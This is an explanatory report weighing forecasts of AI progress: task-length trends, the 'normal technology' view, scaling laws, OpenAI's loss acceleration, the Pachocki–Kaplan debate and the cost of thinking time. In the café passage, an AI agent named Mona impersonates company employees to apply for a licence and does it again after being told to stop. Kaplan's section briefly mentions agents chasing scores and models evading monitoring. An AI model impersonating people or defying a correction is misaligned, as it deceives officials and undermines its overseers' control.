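The argument for a steepening trend is that long tasks need general skills. Todd notes that many people expect an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks to manage projects lasting months. A commenter on his article replied that junior programmers who can finish a multi-week feature are still far from able to direct a huge software project for years. Ryan Greenblatt found in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that time horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be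 about four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's. The trend therefore depends greatly on which tasks the evaluators choose (see *Do task-length measurements predict success at real work?*).

Kwa notes that the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. That sensitivity is partly why the model's authors now give more weight to uplift.

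Those who expect coding skill to carry over to AI research argue that much of the research is engineering. Hyperdimensional says AI researchers spend much of their time optimising complex software, running training experiments and building interfaces, and that a great deal of this is software engineering. Clark, like Anthropic, thinks most AI research is routine engineering. He points to an Anthropic test in which models make a small training program run as fast as possible. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But Clark acknowledges that AI has not produced a new paradigm comparable to the Transformer.

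This premise could most easily fail on research taste. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but only on research tasks with verifiable answers. He also thinks AI's unreliable judgement and imperfect alignment with its users' aims could become the obstacle even if its technical skills keep improving. The section *How much is AI speeding up AI research today?* covers evidence on this from inside the companies.

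Compute is the most obvious possible limit, since millions of extra researchers may add little if they have to wait for chips. "AI 2027" argues that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, according to *ai 2027*, an archive of passages from Alexander's blog. About half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms, so a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress would make overall progress about five times as fast, even if compute growth stayed the same. This calculation assumes that algorithms can improve ten times as fast without ten times as many experiments, which is the point in dispute.

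METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but was not confident in this. Lifland expects data to slow progress a little, and Alexander worries about a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028 (see *Can money, chips, power and data keep growing?*). Alexander says nobody knows how research progresses when talent is far more plentiful than compute. He thinks self-improvement could fizzle out completely or become extremely fast (see *Would faster research make research faster still?*).

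## The slower view: bottlenecks, messy work and gradual adoption

People who expect slower change disagree about why. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think organisations will take decades to reorganise around AI, however good the models become. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, think AI can transform the economy only alongside many other changes, although they eventually expect very fast growth. Other critics think language models lack some ability that more training will not give them. Rapid progress in the models is strong evidence against this last view, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that progress and still expect slow change.

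### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and such technologies can still transform society. Their argument does not depend on models ceasing to improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they wrote that readers nudged towards their view by disappointment with GPT-5 might not have understood the argument.

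Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, divides AI's effect on the economy into four stages:

- Researchers improve the models.
- Companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents.
- Early users learn to work with the products. Programmers, for example, began with casual "vibe coding" and later developed more careful methods.
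- Organisations, jobs and laws change to make full use of the technology.

Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades, and his main example is the electrification of factories. Owners first tried replacing only the steam engine with electric power, which did not work. They needed 40 years to learn that electricity let them put power wherever they wanted it and arrange the whole factory around an assembly line. The change also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. Narayanan said the equivalent change for AI had not really started, even in software engineering.

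Part of the delay comes from unreliable agents. An agent with 70% accuracy on a benchmark might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, and a company could safely give it those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team measured this kind of consistency, as well as how well agents handle small changes in their environment, whether they detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures do. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR's rule of thumb, as Wiblin reports it, is that a model with a 50% success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

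The other part of the delay comes from the mix of tasks in a job. Narayanan splits software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody can maintain and take responsibility for. He estimates that coding was only about a third of the work before AI. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make the whole job no more than 1.5 times as fast. He thinks AI is not shrinking the other two tasks and may be enlarging them.

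Anthropic has evidence that AI is starting to reduce these obstacles. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code, and Anthropic calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged whether the attempts succeeded, and an AI developer is likely to adopt AI more readily than most other organizations.

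The mainstream forecast is that agents will take over much digital work by about 2030. Narayanan instead expects people to stay in control of the work for decades, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting. He also says no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. His example, like Anthropic's, is medicine, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients.

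He says, however, that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He takes this possibility seriously but thinks the term "recursive self-improvement" covers very different things. An AI that tests thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work would be a more elaborate version of existing software. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI would be far harder. According to *At a glance*, their index of essays, he and Kapoor published early evidence in August from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

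Early adoption has been faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. Wiblin calculates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the six months before July 2026, probably faster than any industry of that size in history. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still finds that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Both can be right, because a company can spend heavily on coding agents long before it changes how it is organised. Revenue shows that the third stage is going quickly and says little about the fourth. (The section *Are agents replacing paid digital labour?* covers employment.)

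A more basic objection is that AI, unlike electricity, might be able to redesign the workplace itself. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it can do everything people do, including managing other AIs. The blogger sees no reason why it could not, since developers can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train on the recordings. If that is right, new companies could use AI managers from the start and avoid the slow reorganisation that old ones face, though they would still need licences, customers and somebody to hold legally responsible. Narayanan's case that adoption will take decades is therefore strongest in regulated work such as medicine and law, and weaker where a new firm can sell a cheaper digital product.

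### Growth that needs more than intelligence

Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became much more powerful, but agriculture, transport, law and finance changed at the same time, and people moved to cities. Similarly, he expects smart AI to be one of many changes.

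Economists call inputs complements when having more of one makes the others more valuable. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, model an economy with an intelligence sector, which AI can expand very quickly, and a physical sector, which it cannot. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. In a simple case with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, output is

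*Y* = 2 / (1/*P* + 1/*I*)

where *P* is physical capability and *I* is intelligence. If both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises it to about 1.8, and unlimited intelligence raises it only to 2. To get further, the economy needs more factories, vehicles and laboratories.

Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless expect explosive growth, because AI that could do most jobs would let the economy expand many inputs together. They disagree with the faster view about where that growth will start. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Erdil wrote with Matthew Barnett, argues that most of a researcher's tasks depend on abilities such as acting independently and keeping track of a long project. An AI with all those abilities could do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth far more in total. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from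 AI R&D?*, a summary and critique of the essay, cites historical evidence that research and development has contributed only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity.

Their dates were late by the industry's standards. Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does in around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) pointed out that most people would still consider this aggressive. He said that no existing trend can be extended to full automation. AI had automated so little of the economy that extending the pace of automation so far would give a date centuries away, which he also rejected.

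Besiroglu counted major abilities instead. In about ten years, AI had learned to play complex games, use language, and then reason and write code. That was roughly one major ability for every thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought AI might still need to stay coherent over long periods, act autonomously and fully understand images and sound. But he expected compute to grow only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold before AI took up a sizable share of world output, which at the same rate would add about one more ability.

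Progress was faster than this. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes four to five years, yet in a single year the length of tasks that Anthropic's best model could handle rose from an hour and a half to 12 hours. That is a large advance in the long-term coherence that Besiroglu thought was missing. The count of major abilities was always unreliable, because someone has to decide what qualifies as one. Erdil had also said in the interview that AI could not properly book a flight. By mid-2026, an AI agent managing a café in Stockholm had arranged its electricity and broadband and applied to the police for outdoor seating.

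Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, wrote that engineers had to keep coding agents on a "very short leash". That was out of date within about seven months, when programmers began leaving Claude to work alone for 10 or 20 hours. But the essay correctly predicted that AI would soon write most code without immediately eliminating most engineering jobs. It suggested that software engineering might be among the first white-collar jobs AI partly automates but among the last it fully automates, because a full replacement would have to handle nearly everything people do at a computer.

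That prediction still stands, and so does the argument about complements. AI research seems to be changing sooner than most other work, which fits the faster view better than Erdil and Barnett's. But they were writing about automating a researcher's *whole* job, which no company has done. Research at AI companies may also face a shortage of its own complement, compute (see *Would faster research make research faster still?*). Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, also reports a more radical hypothesis, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. If so, even an economy with plenty of everything else would gain little from smarter AI.

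### An ability that scaling may not supply

An employee who has spent six months at a company knows its customers, its software and the mistakes to avoid. A model's parameters stay fixed, so it starts each job with only the text it receives. It can keep notes, but reading them may be a poor substitute for learning. Patel argued in 2025 that this inability to learn on the job would keep AI out of much ordinary work. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that language models learn to imitate human writing rather than learning from the results of their own actions, as animals do. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI needs a "world model", an internal model that predicts the results of its actions.

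The mainstream forecast expects more training and thinking time to be enough, but these critics predicted that AI would need a major new idea. According to Wiblin, Patel's interviews made this the dominant mood in the industry in October 2025. That month, the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying the new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

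Wiblin found no progress on learning from experience or world models that would explain the change. Developers had used more data and compute, and the models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step. This is strong evidence against the claim that agents needed a new architecture to do significant work. It fits the view of Erdil and colleagues, who consider the missing skills "a data problem, not an algorithms problem" and expect models to learn on the job once developers train them in realistic enough simulated workplaces.

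The critics can still point to work that is less tidy than programming. In the Stockholm café experiment, Andon Labs put an AI called Mona in charge of two baristas. Mona sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and ordered 120 eggs although the café cannot cook them. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence, and after staff told it to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses are weak evidence, but repeating a mistake straight after a correction is the kind of failure to expect if Patel is right.

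AA-Briefcase is a broader test that gives models a month's worth of work in fields such as product management. Wiblin reports that Claude Fable 5, the leading model in July, met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. Time horizons may not show this weakness because METR compares AI with people who have never seen the software. Wiblin thinks someone who works on it every day might finish some tasks in as little as a tenth of the time. Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company data raises a related doubt (see *Do task-length measurements predict success at real work?*).

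Narayanan gives a newer version of the argument in his keynote. People working on a hard problem gradually find better ways of representing it, so they can sleep on it and see further the next day. Today's models cannot improve their representations this way, he says, and research on continual learning is mostly about stopping models from forgetting facts and skills. He suspects this is why language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great moments of insight in which a scientist connects two unrelated fields. He calls these ideas hypotheses that need testing.

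Narayanan's example was already doubtful when he gave it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, announced two months earlier, used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few specialists in the problem would have known. The model listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, worked through them until one was left and kept going until it succeeded. Narayanan had allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, but AI produced much bigger mathematical results that autumn. The rest of his argument concerns work whose answers are hard to check. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof, but they have no such test of whether a research question was worth asking.

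### How progress could stall, according to Anthropic

Anthropic includes the missing-ability argument in the stall scenario of *When AI builds itself*. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Developers would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer. Progress could also stall if chip production, electricity grids or connections between computers cannot grow fast enough, or if an outside shock suddenly cuts the supply of compute or power.

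The company thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, including less tangible ones such as code quality. "We have not yet seen that curve bend," it wrote in June. The doubled pace that METR found at the company in the autumn also suggests that a stall is unlikely.

This is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence about the next few years. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is *r*(1 − *y*/*K*), where *r* is the initial rate, *y* is the current level and *K* is the ceiling. A capability at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of the initial rate, which in noisy data would look like no slowdown. If it had started by doubling every four months, it would reach half the ceiling about 13 months later and be growing at half the initial rate. Anthropic's curves also cover only what it can measure, and a great researcher's judgement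 is among the hardest things to measure.

Narayanan agrees with Anthropic that today's models would keep changing the economy even if AI progress stalled, but he expects the change to take much longer. Anthropic's example is Project Glasswing, in which its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. Fixing flaws has now replaced finding them as the slow part of defending software.

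## Does more training still buy more capability?

At the end of 2024, many people thought the stall that Anthropic considers unlikely had begun. OpenAI had not released its large Orion model as a premium product, and Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus. The newsletter Understanding AI took this as a strong sign that the bigger models were not much better. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end". GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. By late 2026, OpenAI's pretraining was advancing quickly again, and researchers disagreed about why.

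### How loss falls as training grows

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources that go into training it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula that is still the standard form:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many smaller training runs. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can be sure what name a novelist will give the next character. The second term is the extra loss from a model too small to capture every pattern, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text.

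Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget who trains a larger model has to use less data. Suppose *E* is 1.7, the other two terms add up to 0.25 and both exponents are 0.3. With ten times the compute, the developer could make the model and the dataset each about 3.2 times larger. Both terms would then shrink by a factor of 3.2^0.3, or about 1.4. The reducible part of the loss would fall 29%, from 0.25 to 0.18, but the total loss would fall only from 1.95 to 1.88.

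The 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, with no irreducible term. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. A developer who gets a modest improvement from ten times the compute is seeing the diminishing returns that the law predicts.

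Researchers have not agreed on why the curve is a power law. One explanation is that language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones, and that models learn the common ones first. Suppose the *k*-th most common pattern contributes to the loss in proportion to *k*^−(1+*a*), and a model has learned the first *n*. The remaining patterns then contribute a total roughly proportional to *n*^−*a*, which is a power law in *n*. If this explanation is right, progress slows steadily but never stops, because there are always rarer patterns to learn. But a scaling law is a curve fitted to past training runs, and it could fail at sizes nobody has tried.

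### Getting more from the same compute

A developer can also lower loss with better algorithms or better data. Researchers often combine these gains with hardware growth into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, a training run achieves what previously took twice as many calculations. tmychow assumes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that efficiency improves fourfold each year. If physical compute also grows fourfold each year, effective compute grows sixteenfold, and loss should fall by about 13% a year at the 2020 exponent.

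The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, shows how small improvements in training methods add up. Contestants may change only the training method, not the task or the hardware. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. They did it in 82 steps, so the average step made training only about 4% faster. The contest uses a small model, though, and some tricks that work on small models stop helping on large ones.

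Efficiency seems to have mattered more at the frontier than outsiders believed. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that some took far fewer. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 for pretraining alone if OpenAI had kept making each GPT about 100 times larger than the last. Early in 2025 Anthropic had told the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer than 10^26 calculations but that future models would be much bigger.

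McCandlish concludes that much of the recent gain in capability came from algorithms, and that progress could speed up even if training runs do not grow much. This weakens the simplest version of the mainstream forecast, in which larger training runs keep producing better models. It weakens Epoch's version less, because Epoch argues that researchers need a great deal of compute to find better algorithms, and McCandlish also calls compute an important foundation of the research.

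### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but nobody can tell from them what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. If a skill decides one token in 10,000, and a better model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.0005. That change is too small to notice on a graph of loss, even though the model has gone from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Such changes have a larger effect on tasks with many steps.

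The best public record of loss at a leading company comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 paper by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI reports its models' log-perplexity, another name for loss, on a sample of its own internal code. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff as saying that this code makes a very good test because they know it "is not out there" for models to memorise.

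GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use written reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Recent models have scored below 0.8, and Pachocki says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged at this level. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to one that scored about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

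He also says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Mowshowitz accepts this history but questions how much of it loss explains. Training methods, thinking time and loss all improved over the same years, so an ability that appears at a loss of 0.76 may be due in large part to better training methods and more thinking time.

### Where the gains of 2023 to 2025 came from

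OpenAI's loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose substantially. The table combines OpenAI's losses, some as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with index scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 0.91 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 0.904 | 129 |
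| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 0.904 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 0.876 | 138 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 0.902 | 147 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Yes | Close to GPT-4's | 153 |

OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, so all three models have almost identical losses. Yet o3 scores 18 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made possible. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion about the whole period, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

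GPT-4.5 is also evidence that pretraining still worked. It scored about 9 points higher than GPT-4o without being a reasoning model, though OpenAI had probably also improved its other training methods. It disappointed people because reasoning gave a bigger gain for less money. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

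Transformer's article gives two reasons why developers stopped enlarging their pretraining runs in 2025. They had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and they were short of chips. By one estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors at the start of that year, and a run of 10^27 calculations would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The company also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Both reasons suggested that the halt was temporary, and researchers at Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

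During this pause OpenAI's loss fell by only about 2% a year, far less than the 13% in the calculation above. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 exponent was estimated from different text and ignores irreducible loss. But the gap is so large that OpenAI must have used most of its efficiency gains for something other than lowering loss, probably to make models cheaper to train and run.

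### Why loss began to fall faster in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's data for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, plotted by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute should make the yearly fall in loss gradually smaller, so something else must have changed.

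The factor of seven is high partly because the earlier period was slow. From GPT-3.5 to the model that scored 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, averaging nearly 0.06 a year. The pace since February is less than three times that average. The steep line also covers less than a year of releases, so one or two unusual models could change it considerably.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests how this could have happened. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply all the improvements it had saved up and use the computing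 capacity it had been building. Outsiders estimate that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months, and gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five to six months apart, which is long enough to increase scale further.

This explanation fits the dates well. It also fits a prediction Epoch's researchers made before the acceleration, that large pretraining runs would resume once developers had enough chips. gw argues that it should be the default explanation and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

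AI assistance cannot easily explain the start of the acceleration. Coding agents became much more useful around November 2025, and a model released in March must have been in training around then or soon after. Most of the research behind it was older. AI could have contributed more to later models, and Pachocki says it has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent ones. By analogy with mathematics, he thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The need for experiments weakens that analogy, as he partly concedes. Researchers have to test a new pretraining method in a training run, whereas mathematicians can check a proof without one.

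The acceleration may also be partly an illusion. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data. A small sample makes each score less precise. However, every model is tested on the same sample, so if it happens to contain unusually hard code, all the scores fall together and the differences between them change much less.

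A more specific concern is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used the same one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but switched to another with GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for this. Suppose a model's losses on a passage of 250 tokens add up to 225, an average of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the passage into 230 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total stays at 225 but the average rises to 0.98. The switch could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early line too flat. It could not have produced the fall since February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

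The test text itself could be misleading, and neither correction would fix that. OpenAI measures loss on code, so a developer that trains on more code will improve its score without improving its models equally at everything else. As a partial check, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test with the same tokenizer, a result Microsoft describes as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. So another company's model has also reached a loss well below GPT-4's, although Microsoft may have shifted its training towards code too.

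A delayed return to large-scale pretraining is the most likely main cause of the improvement. AI has probably contributed to the latest models, and measurement problems may exaggerate the contrast with earlier years. The record is good evidence that pretraining can still improve models, but much weaker evidence that AI is already driving the improvement.

### What the public index shows

Loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index measures finished models. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year. In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. At 14 points a year from the score of o1-mini, one of the first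 reasoning models, the best score would have been about 167 by then, so the record was roughly half a year ahead of the trend.

Between February and November 2026 the best score rose from 156 to 174, or about 23 points a year. That is around 1.6 times the earlier rate, a much smaller acceleration than the one in OpenAI's loss. The units are not comparable, and individual scores are uncertain by about plus or minus three points, but these scores are not evidence that finished models have been improving seven times as fast.

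Epoch AI dates the earlier acceleration to April 2024, when growth in the index became 90% faster, and finds a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons that October. In another analysis, Epoch AI says it cannot cleanly separate the causes, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and long written reasoning within the same few months. Progress sped up on three of the four measures in that analysis. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of task, so the newer training may improve some abilities much more than others.

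The blogger nostalgebraist offers a reason to doubt that the more recent acceleration comes from AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he separates the index by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did only in late 2025. If each company sped up once, the second acceleration may be Anthropic's version of the first, as large-scale reinforcement learning began to produce gains there too. Agents in 2024 were too weak for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's gains. The data for individual companies are sparse, but a doubling of pace at one company need not have a new cause (see *How much is AI speeding up AI research today?*).

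### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It includes Anthropic's own record, in which loss also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it would make a poor limit on its own.

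His main objection is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model with almost no change in loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, according to IT之家. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

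Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, following Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A developer facing a limit on loss could pretrain a smaller model and rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that potentially less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores or pursue unintended goals. He would rather combine an index of finished models' abilities with tests of whether the models can evade monitoring and measures of how much AI speeds up research.

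Comparing companies is also difficult because each one uses its own test data and tokenizer. Kaplan says that outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not their heights. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. A developer calculates this by adding up the loss over a whole text, dividing by ln 2 to convert it to bits, and dividing again by the text's length in bytes. The unit then stays the same whether the tokens are long or short. Researchers at Google DeepMind say in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a model with a low score may still give inaccurate answers.

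Pachocki had already acknowledged most of this. He wrote that loss misses the gains from reasoning and is hard to compare across companies, and he never proposed using it alone. He and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much weight to give it. Kaplan's examples show that loss does not measure total capability, but they do not show that pretraining has stopped mattering. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o suggests that it still matters.

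### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be to give several base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and thinking time, and compare the finished models. If the ones with lower loss did much better, pretraining would account for a large share of recent gains. AI companies could do this with models they already have, but it would be expensive, and a training recipe designed for one model might not suit another.

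To explain the acceleration, researchers would need OpenAI to disclose how much compute each pretraining run used. They could then calculate how much of the fall in loss came from scale and how much from better methods. They would also need to know when people or AI systems first proposed those methods. An idea from 2024 that OpenAI first used in 2026 would support gw's account. Bits-per-byte scores on a larger and more varied set of unpublished text would show whether the acceleration extends beyond OpenAI's code.

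The next models will provide some evidence even without these disclosures. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, in about five months, compared with more than three years at the earlier pace. If the company has mainly been using up a backlog of research and computing capacity, the loss should fall more slowly as the backlog runs out, whereas it should keep falling as fast or faster if AI is finding better pretraining methods at a growing rate. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test, the lowest any model could reach. Pachocki expects that close to that floor, smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence.

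## How much does thinking time buy, and what does it cost?

OpenAI's o3 outperforms GPT-4o partly because of extra training and partly because it writes out long reasoning before each answer. That reasoning costs money every time the model is used. If most of the recent progress came from longer thinking, AI could become able to do a job before it is cheap enough to be worth using.

### Ways to spend more compute on an answer

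The most familiar way to give a model more thinking time is to let it write a longer chain of reasoning. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so it can use its written reasoning as scratch paper. It can split a problem into steps, check a result or abandon a failed approach.

Another way is to make many separate attempts and pick one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

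1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 5% and *k* = 50, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But the user needs one answer, so something has to pick out the right one. A computer can run tests on a program or check a formal proof. Where no such check exists, developers often take a majority vote or have another model score the attempts. In this example, two or three of the 50 answers would be right on average, so a wrong answer that came up four times would beat them in a vote.

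In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of maths problems with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. Neither voting nor scoring models could reliably find the rare correct answers. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that doubling the attempts per problem from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60% to 69%, but the accuracy of the answers the system selected stayed at 38%.

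The formula also applies only to individual problems, not to a test average. A model that averages 5% on a test may have a 5% chance on every problem, or it may always solve one problem in 20 and never solve the others. Fifty attempts would raise its score to 92% in the first case and leave it at 5% in the second. Wiblin points out that extra attempts help real models only with tasks they sometimes complete. By METR's rule of thumb, unlimited retries would raise a model's success rate on tasks at its 50% time horizon only to about two thirds, because the model never completes the rest.

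A developer can also use a team of agents, in which one agent divides up a job, others work on the parts and another may check the results. Teams finish sooner, and they can also read less text in total, because an agent normally rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a single agent that takes 100 steps reads about 10 million tokens, whereas ten agents that take ten steps each read about 1.1 million between them. In practice the saving is smaller, because every agent needs background on the job, someone has to combine the parts, and AI companies charge less for text that a model has recently read.

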